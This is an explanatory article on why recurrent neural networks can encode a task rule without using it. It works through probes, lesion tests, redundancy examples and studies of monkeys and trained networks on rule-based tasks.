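# Encoded but unused task rules in recurrent neural networks

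## What it means to encode a rule and to use it

A recurrent neural network is an artificial neural network whose units receive their own previous activity as input, so it can carry information through time. Neuroscientists and machine-learning researchers train such networks on laboratory tasks in which the right answer depends on a rule, such as "respond if the two pictures match", and then search the trained network for traces of the rule. They usually find some. One unit may be more active under one rule than under another, or a simple classifier may recover the rule from the activity of all the units together. But sometimes the network's behaviour does not depend on the unit or pattern that encodes the rule, so finding one does not show that the network uses it to answer correctly.

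*Epiphenomenal representations of abstract rules in a connectionist model* (AlKhamissi, ElNokrashy and colleagues, 2022) makes the claim most directly, though it is a conference abstract without figures. Its agent developed units that tracked the rule of a picture task, and deleting those units had "minimal impact on performance". In *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) quantified a similar case in ten recurrent networks trained to judge either the motion or the colour of a stimulus, depending on a context signal. A regression recovered the context almost perfectly from a single direction of activity (R² above 0.999), and deleting that direction changed accuracy by less than 0.5%.

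The two results cast doubt on whether the trace of the rule that the researcher found is the one the network uses. Neither result shows that a network can do such a task without the rule. On a well-balanced task it can't, which can be proved in a few lines.

### The network, the lesion and the probe

*Effective pruning of task-trained recurrent neural networks using noisy fluctuations* (2026) gives a current statement of the usual equations, in continuous time. A computer runs them in small steps, and in that form they read

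$$v_t = (1-\alpha)\,v_{t-1} + \alpha\,(W_{rec}h_{t-1} + W_{in}u_t + b), \qquad h_t = \phi(v_t),$$

$$y_t = W_{out}h_t + b_{out}.$$

Here $u_t$ is the input at step $t$ (the pictures and the cue), $v_t$ is the summed drive to each unit, and $\phi$ is a nonlinear function, such as tanh, that turns drive into activity. The vector $h_t$, with one number per unit, is the hidden state. The matrix $W_{rec}$ holds the connection weights among the units, $W_{in}$ those from the input, and $W_{out}$ those to the output $y_t$. The vectors $b$ and $b_{out}$ are biases. The number $\alpha$, the step length divided by the units' time constant, sets how fast old drive fades. Training adjusts the weights and biases, which then stay fixed while the researcher studies the network.

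Yang and Wang (2020), in *Artificial neural networks for neuroscientists*, draw such a network "unrolled" in time, as a stack of layers with one layer per time step. The drawing shows two routes from a unit to the response. A unit can act on the output directly through $W_{out}$, or it can act on other units through $W_{rec}$ and reach the output several steps later. A unit with no output weight may therefore still have a large effect on the response.

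A lesion, or ablation, sets chosen units to zero, or to their average value, while the trained network runs. Researchers generally apply it at every time step, as Saha and colleagues did with their directions. A single deletion might not last, because if other units still carry the rule, or if the cue is still on, the next update can restore the deleted value. The replacement value matters too. Mueller (2024) notes in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* that zeroing is generally not considered principled unless zero is the unit's default. If a unit's value always stays between 0.6 and 0.9, forcing it to zero may disturb the network for reasons unrelated to the rule.

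A probe is a classifier that a researcher trains to read a variable from the hidden state. The commonest kind is linear:

$$P(\text{match rule} \mid h_t) = \sigma(\theta^{\top}h_t + c),$$

where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and the researcher fits $\theta$ and $c$ on some trials and tests them on others. The probe is no part of the network, and nothing obliges the network's own weights to read the hidden state in the way the probe does.

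### The match/non-match task

Much of this literature uses a task from experiments on monkeys by Wallis, Anderson and Miller (2001), reported in *Single neurons in prefrontal cortex encode abstract rules*. Two pictures appear in succession, and a cue sets the rule for the trial. The match rule is to respond if the second picture is the same as the first, and the non-match rule is to respond if it differs. Both rules are abstract in that they hold for pictures the animal or network has never seen.

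Let $R = +1$ for the match rule and $R = -1$ for the non-match rule, and let $S = +1$ when the pictures are the same and $S = -1$ when they differ. If $+1$ means responding and $-1$ means holding back, the correct action is the product $RS$. The network should respond when the pictures are the same under the match rule or different under the non-match rule, and hold back otherwise.

Now suppose that the experimenter uses both rules equally often and picks the rule independently of the pictures. Take a network whose response $Y$ depends on the pictures, and perhaps on some internal noise, but in no way on the rule. It is correct when $Y = RS$, which (since every quantity is $+1$ or $-1$) is the same as $R = YS$. But $YS$ contains no information about the rule, and the rule is a fair coin. Therefore

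$$P(Y = RS) = P(R = YS) = \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

Such a network cannot score above 50%, however well it processes the pictures. If the rule affects the response on a fraction $f$ of trials and the network is at chance on the others, accuracy is at most $f + (1-f)/2$, so a score of 90% requires the rule to affect the response on at least 80% of trials.

The trials must be balanced for accuracy to show that a network uses the cue. If 80% of trials followed the match rule, a network that always applied that rule would score 80% without access to the cue. If the rules were equally common but the experimenter showed mostly identical pairs under the match rule and mostly different pairs under the other, a network could respond on every trial and be right most of the time.

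With balanced trials, high accuracy proves that information about the rule reaches the response by some path. Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues (2022) rely on the same inference in *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number*. They choose a behaviour that a model can produce only by using a given property, such as picking "goes" over "go" to agree with a singular subject, and take success as proof that the model uses that property. Success doesn't show which encoding of the property the model uses. They found that BERT, the language model they studied, uses separate subspaces for the singular/plural distinction in nouns and in verbs.

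"Same or different" has no value until the second picture arrives. If the cue is gone by then, the network must have stored the rule during the delay, and a plain recurrent network can store it only in the hidden state. (The agent of AlKhamissi and colleagues also had an associative memory, which could also have held the rule.) Once the network has combined the rule with the pictures, the hidden state needs to hold only the product $RS$. A probe that finds the rule at the moment of response may therefore be detecting information that the network has already used.

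### Encoded and used

Both words need a carrier, meaning the unit, group of units or direction under discussion, and a time in the trial.

A carrier encodes the rule if an outside observer can recover the rule from it on new trials better than by guessing. Lasri and colleagues measure how much is encoded by how far a probe reduces uncertainty about the rule. With two equally common rules, the initial uncertainty is one bit, and the amount encoded is one bit minus the average uncertainty that remains once the probe is given the carrier's value. This amount depends on the kind of probe, since a flexible probe may fully recover a rule that a linear probe cannot detect.

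The network uses the carrier if changing the rule it carries, with everything else in the hidden state fixed, changes the network's responses. To test this, the researcher overwrites the carrier's value and lets the network continue running. For a purely linear readout, the condition is that the readout gives the overwritten part nonzero weight. Use also comes in degrees, since the change may alter the response on every trial or on one in fifty.

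| | Changing the carrier changes responses | Changing the carrier leaves responses alone |
|---|---|---|
| **A probe recovers the rule** | Encoded and used: the usual assumption about a rule-selective unit | Encoded but unused: the subject here |
| **A probe does not recover the rule** | The probe is too weak, or the carrier matters for something other than the rule | Neither: the carrier is idle, or serves some behaviour outside the task |

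No carrier belongs in the lower left cell, because a carrier can't pass on a rule that it doesn't contain. Lasri and colleagues state that extractability is necessary for use but not sufficient. Apparent exceptions occur when the probe fails to detect a rule that the carrier contains. Suppose that two units have the same sign under the match rule and opposite signs under the non-match rule, and that each unit is positive half the time under both rules. Neither unit is informative alone, so a logistic regression learns zero weights and performs at chance, but a later nonlinear step in the network can still recover the rule from the pair.

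*Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (Ravulapalli and Chadha, 2026) gives a small example of the upper right cell. Let a label $Z$ be 0 or 1 with equal probability, let the model's internal state equal $Z$, and let the model score its two possible answers as $0$ and $Z-2$. The second score is always negative, so the model always gives the first answer. A probe can read the label perfectly from the state, even though the state never changes the model's choice. The label does change the second score, from $-2$ to $-1$. Whether the model "uses" the label therefore depends on whether behaviour is defined as choices or scores, and researchers have to specify which. For the match task, the natural measure is the response.

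A single deletion is not enough to test whether a real network uses a piece of information. Elazar and colleagues proposed a four-part procedure for language models, which *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) sets out. The researcher checks that the information is present, that removing it lowers performance, that removing the same amount of random information lowers performance less, and that putting the information back restores performance. In the group's own experiments, reported in *Amnesic Probing* (2020), some properties failed. For example, probes could read phrase markers from the model's states, but the model did not depend on them when predicting words. One explanation they offer is that the model had dealt with that information at an earlier stage. The same would be true of a task rule that remains encoded after the network has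 compared the pictures.

Comparison with random deletions often shows that the directions a probe finds have no special effect on the network. Rodrigues and Kang (2026), in *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, studied a small recurrent model that solves Sudoku and maze puzzles. Linear probes read task variables from its states with about 90% accuracy, but deleting the probes' directions had no more effect than deleting random ones.

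### Redundant or irrelevant: an example with two units

When lesioning units doesn't change a network's behaviour, the units may be irrelevant to that behaviour or redundant. Redundant units contribute to the behaviour, but something else carries enough of the same information to compensate for their loss. Two toy networks show the difference exactly.

Networks A and B each have two units, $h_1$ and $h_2$, which both always equal the rule: $+1$ for match and $-1$ for non-match. Network A applies the rule given by the sign of $0.5h_1 + 0.5h_2$, and network B applies the rule given by the sign of $h_2$. Each network multiplies that sign by $S$ to get its response, and guesses if the sign is zero. Both networks are always correct, and in both a probe can read the rule from $h_1$ without error. Removing $h_1$ doesn't change either network's responses. On a match trial, network A is left with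 $0.5$, which is still positive, and network B doesn't use $h_1$.

Further interventions separate them.

| Intervention | Accuracy of network A | Accuracy of network B |
|---|---|---|
| Set $h_1$ to 0 | 100% | 100% |
| Set $h_2$ to 0 | 100% | 50% |
| Set both to 0 | 50% | 50% |
| Set $h_1$ to the wrong rule, ordinary size ($-R$) | 50% | 100% |
| Set $h_1$ to the wrong rule, three times the size ($-3R$) | 0% | 100% |

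Removing $h_2$ reduces network B to guessing but does not impair network A. Removing both $h_1$ and $h_2$ reduces both networks to guessing, so this test distinguishes them only when combined with the single removals. In network A, neither single removal hurts performance, but removing both does, which indicates that $h_1$ and $h_2$ are redundant. In network B, removing both does no more damage than removing $h_2$ alone, so $h_1$ contributes nothing even when it is the only carrier left.

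Erasing every readable trace of the rule from the hidden state would not show which of the two units the network uses. The units always agree, so an ordinary regularised probe weights them equally, and deleting its direction sets both to zero. This is the case in the third row of the table, and it only confirms that the network needs the rule, which the 50% argument already established.

The wrong-value test, by contrast, gives $h_1$ the opposite sign to $h_2$. On a match trial, setting $h_1$ to $-1$ in network A gives $-0.5 + 0.5 = 0$, a tie. Setting it to $-3$ gives $-1.5 + 0.5 = -1$, and the network applies the wrong rule on every trial. The test uses the larger value because the weights may be unequal. With weights of 0.4 and 0.6, setting $h_1$ to $-1$ would give $-0.4 + 0.6 = 0.2$ and leave the rule unchanged, even though $h_1$ would suffice on its own if $h_2$ were removed.

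Philosophers of causation call the problem with network A overdetermination. *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality* (2017) reports that this is commonly defined as having two or more distinct sets of causes, each sufficient for the outcome. A deletion test checks whether the outcome would have failed without a given cause, but under overdetermination the outcome would still have occurred without any single one of them. Mueller warns that interpretability research has the same problem because it relies on the counterfactual theory of causation, and so misses certain causes entirely.

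In Network B, the cue sets both units, but only $h_2$ affects the response. On trials with identical pictures, $h_1$ still predicts the response perfectly because the cue causes both. *Causal interpretation rules for encoding and decoding models in neuroimaging* (2015) uses this pattern to show that a brain signal can predict a response, and look statistically just like a cause of it, without being one.

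Large wrong values are risky. *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality* points out that removing a cause means giving a variable some other value, which may itself be a new cause. In a hypothetical third network, $h_1$ affects the response only below a threshold of $-2$. It normally stays between $-1$ and $+1$, so it has no influence, with or without $h_2$. Setting it to $-5$ may flip the response, and the experiment would then reveal a connection that the network never uses on the task. Values from real trials under the other rule avoid this problem but are sometimes too weak to overcome the other carriers.

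Redundancy also gets harder to detect as more units share the rule. Suppose $n$ units share it equally, each with weight $1/n$. Without noise, deleting all but one leaves accuracy at 100%. Switching units to the wrong rule is a more sensitive test, since the response flips as soon as more than half have switched. In a noisy network, deletions lower accuracy sooner because $k$ losses shrink the signal to $(n-k)/n$ of its original size, but the loss of one unit among hundreds could easily go unnoticed. Researchers can't test every combination, since a network of 256 units, the size that Saha and colleagues trained, has 32,640 pairs and $2^{256}$ possible subsets. They have to choose in advance which units or directions to remove together, usually by how strongly they reflect the rule. If a backup copy lies outside the chosen set, a carrier that the network uses will appear unused.

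## Evidence from decoding: rules can be read from the hidden state

Before lesioning anything, researchers have to find the units or directions that reflect the rule. Most of their methods come from neuroscience, where the problem first arose.

### Rule-selective neurons in monkeys

A neuron that responds differently to the two cues of the match/non-match task may be responding to their colour or sound rather than to the rule. In *Single neurons in prefrontal cortex encode abstract rules*, Wallis and colleagues controlled for this by giving each rule two cues from different senses. For one monkey, a drop of juice or a blue background meant "match", and no juice or a green background meant "non-match". For the other monkey, tones replaced the colours, low for match and high for non-match. A neuron that encodes the rule should respond alike to juice and blue, which have nothing physical in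 common, and differently to blue and green.

The monkeys chose correctly on 92% and 84% of trials, and on 70% of trials when they saw a picture for the first time. The researchers recorded from 492 neurons in the prefrontal cortex, a region where damage often makes it hard to follow rules. They used an analysis of variance to divide the variation in each neuron's activity among the rule, the sense through which the cue arrived, the first picture, and combinations of these. A neuron counted as rule-selective if the rule had an effect (at p < 0.01) that did not depend on the cue or the picture. Two hundred neurons (41%) met this criterion. About five would be expected to meet it by chance in each of the two periods tested, the first picture and the delay after it.

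About half of the 200 neurons were more active under the match rule and half under the non-match rule. By a stricter test, the activity of 91 neurons separated the four cues cleanly into two pairs. Of these neurons, 69 paired the cues by rule and only 15 by sense.

The activity could not reflect a planned response, because the monkey did not yet know whether the second picture would match. Wallis and colleagues concluded that it reflected the rules that "the monkeys were using to guide their behaviour". The monkeys' accuracy shows that they were using the rules, but the recordings can't establish that they relied on these neurons to do so. The analysis also left out error trials, so it can't show whether the signal weakened or reversed when a monkey got the rule wrong.

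### From single units to probes

With an artificial network, the researcher runs balanced trials with the weights fixed, records each unit at a chosen moment (say, the last step of the delay), and averages its activity over match trials, $a_M$, and non-match trials, $a_N$. Wallis and colleagues measured the size of the difference with the index

$$SI = \frac{a_N - a_M}{a_N + a_M}.$$

Averages of 0.6 under match and 0.4 under non-match give an index of $-0.2$. The index suits firing rates, which are never negative. But a tanh unit may average $0.3$ under one rule and $-0.3$ under the other, which makes the denominator zero. For such units it is safer to divide the difference by the standard deviation across trials, a ratio we call $d$.

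Statistical significance means less in a network than in a monkey, because it is easy to simulate a very large number of trials. With $n$ trials per rule and an effect size of $d$, the usual test statistic is roughly $d\sqrt{n/2}$. A unit with $d = 0.05$ reaches about 3.5 after 10,000 trials per rule, which is significant at p < 0.001. Yet guessing the rule from that unit on a single trial would be right only about 51% of the time. A count of "rule-selective units" therefore needs an accompanying effect size.

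Researchers use linear probes because testing units one at a time can miss a rule that many units carry weakly. Scoring the probe on held-out trials is essential because, with 256 units and 200 trials, a linear probe can almost always separate the training trials perfectly, even if the labels are random. Researchers also refit the probe with shuffled rule labels to estimate chance performance.

Another problem is that a probe more flexible than a linear one may learn the task itself. In the match task, for example, the hidden state after the decision might hold only the comparison $S$ and the correct action $RS$. A flexible probe can multiply the two and recover $R$ exactly, although the network may never compute this product. *Pareto Probing* (2020) describes the received view that probes should be simple for this reason, and argues for weighing accuracy against complexity explicitly. Another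 safeguard, which it credits to Hewitt and Liang, is to subtract the probe's accuracy on a control version of the task from its accuracy on the real one. They call the difference "selectivity", which is unrelated to the selectivity of a unit.

### Testing whether the encoding is abstract

Ordinary held-out trials contain the same pictures as the training trials. A probe can therefore succeed by learning a separate distinction for each picture, with nothing in common between them. Bernardi, Benna and colleagues (2020), in *The geometry of abstraction in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex*, tested for this by training the probe on some conditions and scoring it on others, a measure they call cross-condition generalisation performance. With two pictures, A and B, it is

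$$G = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[\text{acc}(A \to B) + \text{acc}(B \to A)\right],$$

where $\text{acc}(A \to B)$ is the accuracy on picture-B trials of a probe that has seen only picture-A trials. With more conditions, the researcher averages over every way of dividing them.

Their parallelism score asks about the same property without fitting a probe. For each picture $p$, take the average hidden state under each rule and subtract:

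$$v_p = \bar h(\text{match}, p) - \bar h(\text{non-match}, p).$$

The score is the average cosine between these difference vectors, over all pairs of the $k$ pictures:

$$PS = \frac{2}{k(k-1)}\sum_{p<q}\frac{v_p \cdot v_q}{\lVert v_p\rVert\,\lVert v_q\rVert}.$$

It is 1 if switching the rule moves the hidden state in the same direction for every picture, and 0 if the directions are at right angles. (Bernardi and colleagues try every way of pairing up the conditions and report the highest score. Here the pictures supply the pairing.)

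Two small hidden states, of three units each, show what the measures pick up.

| Trial | Layout X | Layout Y |
|---|---|---|
| Match, picture A | (1, 0, 1) | (1, 0, 1) |
| Non-match, picture A | (−1, 0, 1) | (−1, 0, 1) |
| Match, picture B | (1, 0, −1) | (0, 1, −1) |
| Non-match, picture B | (−1, 0, −1) | (0, −1, −1) |

An ordinary probe can decode the rule perfectly from both layouts. The first unit is enough in X, and the sum of the first two is enough in Y. In X, both difference vectors are $(2, 0, 0)$, so the parallelism score is 1, and a probe trained only on picture A classifies every picture-B trial correctly. In Y, the vectors are $(2, 0, 0)$ and $(0, 2, 0)$, so the score is 0. A probe trained only on picture A puts its weight on the first unit, which is always 0 for picture B, so it performs at chance on picture-B trials.

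All of these measures are computed from the hidden states alone, without the weights that lead from a unit to the response. The idle unit $h_1$ in network B of the earlier two-unit example would therefore score perfectly on decoding, cross-condition generalisation and parallelism. Similarly, a probe's success with the context direction that Saha and colleagues deleted did not show whether the network used that direction.

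### What the scores show in cortex and in networks

Bernardi and colleagues recorded from the hippocampus and two frontal areas while monkeys learned whether to release or hold a button for each of four images. Every 50 to 70 trials the correct actions reversed without warning, so the monkeys had to infer which of two contexts they were in. Four images in two contexts make eight conditions, which can be divided into equal halves in 35 ways. A linear decoder could read nearly all 35 divisions from the neurons' activity. Most of these divisions correspond to nothing in the task, so a variable can evidently be decodable without being relevant to it.

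Cross-condition generalisation was much more selective. The researchers also trained a network with two hidden layers to report whether handwritten digits from 1 to 8 were odd or even, and whether they were large or small. In the last hidden layer, a decoder read all 35 divisions of the digits almost perfectly, but only the two that the network had to report generalised across conditions above chance. This result supports the measure, but those two variables were the network's outputs, whereas a rule is an intermediate quantity that the network has to combine with the pictures before it can respond.

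A low cross-condition generalisation score does not show that the context is unused either. Just after an image appeared, a decoder could read the context from the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, one of the two frontal areas, with about 90% accuracy, while cross-condition generalisation was at chance. This was around when the monkeys needed the context to choose. Bernardi and colleagues suggest that the area may have been mixing context and image nonlinearly to reach the decision. Using the context in this way would break up a parallel layout and so lower the score.

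In *Compositional generalization through abstract representations in human and artificial neural networks*, Ito, Klinger and colleagues (2022) applied the parallelism score to a task with 64 contexts, each combining one of four logical rules (such as "both" or "either"), one of four sensory rules and one of four motor rules. For any two logical rules, there are 16 combinations of the other rules, and so 16 difference vectors to compare. In brain scans of people doing the task, the scores were modest, averaging 0.15 for sensory rules, 0.22 for logical rules and 0.29 for motor rules in the regions where they were statistically significant. Those regions were mainly frontal and parietal for logical rules, and movement areas for motor rules.

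The networks in the same paper were feedforward, not recurrent. Ito and colleagues first trained some of them on simpler tasks with only one or two rules, which raised their parallelism scores. Before any training on the full three-rule task, networks that had skipped this stage got 23% of it right, where chance is 25%. Accuracy was 32% for networks trained on one-rule tasks, 71% for those trained on two-rule tasks, and 92% for those trained on both. During this early training, parallelism and accuracy on the full task correlated at 0.88, and they conclude that abstract representations "directly facilitated" generalisation.

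That claim seems too strong. The parallelism score and accuracy both rise during training, and anything else that improves with training would also correlate with accuracy. In finished networks, adding one-rule practice to two-rule practice raised accuracy from 71% to 92% without significantly raising the parallelism score, which also fits the claim poorly.

### What an untrained network already encodes

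A high score may not even reflect learning. Suppose a network with random weights receives a picture and a cue as separate inputs. Its first summed drive is $W_{in}u$, plus a constant bias, and switching the cue changes the drive by

$$W_{in}(u_{\text{match}} - u_{\text{non-match}}),$$

whatever the picture is. Before the nonlinearity, the parallelism score across pictures is therefore exactly 1. The nonlinearity distorts this somewhat, less so when the drive is small. An untrained network can thus pass a test of abstractness across pictures simply because the cue has its own input lines.

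A harder test, which the design of the monkey experiment allows, is to train a probe on some cues and test it on others. In a random network, the step from "no juice" to "juice" and the step from green to blue depend on different input weights, so they point in unrelated directions. With 256 units, the cosine between two such directions is typically about 0.06 in size. A probe trained on the juice cues should therefore be near chance on the colours, even though a probe trained on all four cues could read the rule easily. If a network passes this test, training has probably taught it that cues for the same rule are equivalent. The test does not show whether the network's responses depend on that encoding.

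Hennig, Romero Pinto and colleagues (2023), in *Emergence of belief-like representations through reinforcement learning*, measured how much a recurrent network encodes before training. Their networks had 50 units and learned to predict a reward that followed an odour after a variable delay. An ideal observer of this task would keep a "belief", a probability for each of 25 hidden states of the task. The networks never received the beliefs as a training target, but a linear regression on their activity explained 61% of the variance in the beliefs in one version of the task and 67% in another. For the same networks before training, the figures were 38% and 41%, so much of the belief information found after training was already present before it.

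Networks with only two units learned to predict reward accurately, even though they encoded the beliefs much less well than larger networks did. The larger networks therefore encoded the beliefs more fully than the task required.

The baseline also has limits, because a network may use an encoding that training didn't create. Hennig and colleagues also froze the random recurrent weights and trained only the output weights. With a suitable scale for the frozen weights, these networks predicted reward nearly as well as fully trained ones. The two kinds differed in how their activity changed over time. After an odour, the activity of the best random networks took around 200 time steps to settle, whereas the ideal beliefs settle after 15. Every fully trained network retained an odour for longer than a reward, as the ideal beliefs do, but the random networks showed no difference on average.

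### Probes that recover what the task did not need

In language processing, doubts about probing became pressing around 2020. Researchers had been reading grammatical properties from the states of trained models and often took success as a sign that the models relied on those properties. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, tested this inference by making a property useless for the task. Their models, several of them recurrent, had to judge whether one sentence follows from another. To test tense, they kept only training pairs in which both sentences were in the past tense, so tense could not help the models answer.

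The probes recovered tense even when it had not varied in training. For a recurrent model that averaged its hidden states over the sentence, a probe identified the tense of new sentences with 82.8% accuracy, compared with 82.9% when the training data had mixed tenses (guessing gives 50%). Much of this accuracy came from the models' initial word vectors, which had been pretrained on large amounts of text. With random initial vectors, accuracy fell to about 63%, which was still above chance and about the same whether or not tense had varied in training.

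A network that has only seen the past tense may have had no reason to discard tense, so researchers used a synthetic task to test whether networks also encode an irrelevant feature that varies during training. The inputs were strings of the letters *a* and *b*, and the network had to say whether two strings began with the same letter. The researchers inserted a *c* at a random position in a randomly chosen half of the strings. The *c* had no bearing on the answer, yet a probe could tell well above chance whether a string contained one. Networks with fewer units encoded the *c* less well but were just as accurate on the task. Enlarging the probe did not reliably raise its accuracy, so the result is unlikely to be due to an overpowered probe.

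The study shows that a network can encode a property that its task does not require. It does not show that the network ignores the property. Showing that requires an intervention, which Ravichander and colleagues described as a promising next step. *Amnesic Probing* took that step in the same year, and the work of Lasri and colleagues followed. The parallel debate about how complex a probe should be, which includes *Pareto Probing*, concerns how well one can measure what a network encodes and cannot settle what the network uses.

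### When the geometry goes with behaviour

Some studies find that the arrangement of activity, and not just its readability, varies with what an animal or a network does. In monkeys studied by Bernardi and colleagues, cross-condition generalisation for the context was lower on error trials than on correct ones, by 0.107 in the hippocampus and by 0.069 and 0.065 in the two frontal areas. Ordinary decoding accuracy also fell, by 0.069, 0.063 and 0.053 respectively, but not significantly. The frontal drops were nearly as large on this measure, and the main difference is that the uncertainty on the decoding figures was about three times as large, so the contrast between the two measures is weaker than the significance results suggest.

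In *Stimulus representation in human frontal cortex supports flexible control in working memory*, Shao, Zhang and Yu (2025) had people remember the orientation of a stimulus, then either reproduce it in a matching test or sort it into a category by a learned rule. How strongly a frontal region encoded the orientation predicted accuracy in the sorting task but not in the matching task. This pattern would be surprising if the signal were unused in both tasks. But the signal encoded the stimulus rather than the rule, and the evidence is a correlation across 24 people.

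*Neural representational geometries reflect behavioral differences in monkeys and recurrent neural networks* (Fascianelli, Battista and colleagues, 2024) is the closest study to the present question. Two monkeys saw a cue that told them either to repeat their previous choice ("stay") or to switch ("shift"). A grey vertical rectangle or a yellow square meant "stay", and a grey horizontal rectangle or a purple square meant "shift". The monkeys were equally accurate, but their prefrontal activity differed. While the cue was on, the first monkey's neurons encoded its shape (rectangle or square) abstractly, and the rule was decodable but did not generalise across conditions. In the second monkey, the rule generalised and the shape did not.

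In the first monkey, shape had the highest cross-condition score of any variable, even though shape alone is useless for this task because each shape goes with both rules. This monkey's reaction times differed between rectangles and squares but not reliably between rules, while the second monkey's differed between rules but not between shapes. The differences were small, and the researchers found them only because the neural results led them to re-examine the behaviour. An encoding that seems irrelevant to which response an animal makes may still be related to how quickly it responds.

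Two monkeys are too few for a correlation, so Fascianelli and colleagues trained 80 recurrent networks on the task, stopping each once it was at least 90% correct. The more strongly a network encoded shape relative to rule, the more its reaction times tended to depend on shape relative to rule. The correlation was 0.35 when they measured the encoding by decoding accuracy and 0.39 when they used cross-condition generalisation. The encoding therefore accounts for roughly 12% to 15% of the variation in the reaction-time measure.

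The correlations with reaction time make it less likely that the encodings are unused, because an unused encoding has no obvious reason to vary with reaction time. But the starting weights and the length of training might affect the encoding and the reaction times separately, which would produce the correlations even if the network didn't use the encoding. Networks that learned quickly kept more of the shape coding from their random starting weights, and the correlation between training length and the relative strength of shape was −0.52, stronger than either correlation with reaction time. A researcher can test whether the encoding affects timing by shifting the network's hidden state along the shape or rule direction during a trial and seeing whether the response comes sooner or later.

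## Evidence from lesions of rule-selective units in agents with a memory

Deleting a network's rule-selective units is a more direct test of whether it needs them than correlations with reaction time, which can't settle the question. AlKhamissi and colleagues tried this on the match/non-match task, using an agent that combined a recurrent network with an associative memory, which returns a saved item when the agent meets the matching cue. Deleting the units that tracked the rule hardly affected performance, but deleting other units in the same network could severely degrade it. The researchers concluded that the agent doesn't use its rule-selective units to guide behaviour after training.

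They presented the work as a poster at Cosyne, a neuroscience conference whose programme committee chooses posters from submitted abstracts, according to its *Program Summary* (2022). Their abstract gives no numbers. It omits how accurate the agent was before or after the lesions, how many units counted as rule-selective, whether the researchers deleted them singly or all together, and how large the comparison lesion was. If the comparison lesion removed far more units than the rule-selective lesion did, the difference in damage would not be surprising.

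"Minimal" is hard to interpret without numbers, because a lesion that makes an otherwise perfect agent guess on 10% of balanced trials lowers its accuracy by only five percentage points.

Deleting other units impairs the agent, so the network can't tolerate every lesion, but those units may not carry the rule. The agent may need them to recognise the pictures, compare them or respond. The pattern of errors would help distinguish these explanations. An agent that has lost the rule but can still compare the pictures might follow the match rule on every trial, getting every match trial right and every non-match trial wrong. An agent that can no longer compare them would score about 50% under each rule.

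### Five explanations for the missing effect

If the lesioned agent still scored well above 50% on balanced trials, the rule still influenced its responses by some route other than the deleted units. At least five explanations fit this result, and further experiments could distinguish between them.

| Explanation | Experiment | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent does not use the rule-selective units | Give them the values they have under the other rule, first in the intact agent and then with other carriers of the rule removed | Responses stay the same both times |
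| The units are redundant | Delete them together with more and more of the other units that carry the rule | Deleting them does no harm while the other carriers remain, but lowers accuracy once those are gone |
| The rule reaches the response through the memory | Replace what the memory returns with what it returns under the other rule | The agent follows the replaced rule |
| The rule reaches the response through less selective units | Replace the values of those units only | The agent follows the replaced rule |
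| The units mattered during training but no longer do | Repeat the lesion at earlier stages of training, and train new agents while suppressing rule selectivity | Early lesions do more harm than late ones, and early suppression impairs learning |

These explanations overlap because both require something other than the rule-selective units, possibly the memory, to carry the rule. AlKhamissi and colleagues favour the explanation that the agent doesn't use these units at test time, but redundancy would produce the same lesion result.

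### How a memory can return the rule to the network

The abstract doesn't describe how the memory works, but two earlier papers by overlapping teams describe similar agents in full. One of them, *The Emergence of Abstract and Episodic Neurons in Episodic Meta-RL* (AlKhamissi, ElNokrashy and Spranger, 2021), uses an agent design from *Been There, Done That* (Ritter, Wang and colleagues, 2018). Many recurrent agents reset their hidden state after each episode, a block of trials with the same task, and so lose what they worked out during it. In Ritter and colleagues' design, the agent saves its state at the end of the episode, together with a context signal that identifies the task. When a similar context appears again, the memory returns the saved state.

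The recurrent network is an LSTM (long short-term memory). Each of its units has an internal value, the cell state, and learned gates between 0 and 1 control what enters it and what stays. In the 2021 agent the update is

$$c_t = i_t \odot \tilde c_t + f_t \odot c_{t-1} + r_t \odot \tanh(m_t),$$

$$r_t = \sigma(W_{rx}x_t + W_{rh}h_{t-1} + b_r).$$

Here $c_t$ lists the cell states of all the units, $\tilde c_t$ is new content computed from the input, $m_t$ is the saved state that the memory returns, and $\odot$ means multiplying unit by unit. The input gate $i_t$ sets how much new content enters, the forget gate $f_t$ sets how much of the old state remains, and the reinstatement gate $r_t$ sets how much of the saved state comes back. The reinstatement gate depends on the current input $x_t$ and the units' previous output $h_{t-1}$, through learned weights and a learned bias.

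Suppose a unit saved the match rule as a value of 0.8, and its cell state is now empty. With a reinstatement gate of 0.95, the unit recovers $0.95 \times \tanh(0.8) \approx 0.63$. With a gate of 0.05, it recovers about 0.03. The saved value then has almost no effect on the network, although a probe could easily read it from the memory.

The gates act unit by unit, so a value saved from one unit returns only to that unit. Deleting a unit at every time step therefore removes both its current value and its saved one. If the 2022 agent had a memory of this kind, the memory could compensate for the deleted rule-selective units only by restoring the rule in other units.

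Emptying this memory is a milder lesion than zeroing units, because the agent has had ample training without the memory's contents. The memory returns a vector of zeros whenever the agent encounters a task for the first time.

### Lesions chosen by gate value

AlKhamissi and colleagues trained the 2021 agent on a simplified version of the Harlow task, in which it has to learn which of two objects brings a reward. The agent stands on a ring of 16 cells, sees eight of them and can move left or right. It first brings a cross to the centre of its view. Two objects then appear, and it turns towards one of them. One object earns a reward of 1 and the other a penalty of 1 in all six trials of an episode. The agent can only guess on the first trial with a new pair of objects. If the same task comes up again later, the memory allows it to choose correctly on the first trial.

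The researchers trained the 256-unit network 50 times from different starting weights, for 25,000 episodes each, and analysed the 30 runs that earned the most reward. The proportions they report therefore describe successful agents. During training, the reinstatement gates settled at values that hardly depended on the input. At retrieval, about 25% of units had gates biased open (0.9 or higher) and about 30% had gates biased closed (below 0.1). The researchers called units towards the open end "episodic", because they carry information about a particular episode, and units towards the closed end "abstract", because they seemed to hold knowledge common to all episodes.

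They then zeroed units in order of gate value. Deleting the units with gates above 0.9 lowered performance on the first trial of familiar tasks by about 30%, but the time the agent took to find the cross stayed roughly constant until nearly every unit was deleted. Deleting units from the lowest gate value upward made the agent slower to find the cross and also lowered its first-trial performance, though more gradually. This is not a double dissociation, in which each lesion would impair one function and spare the other, because deleting the "abstract" units impaired both.

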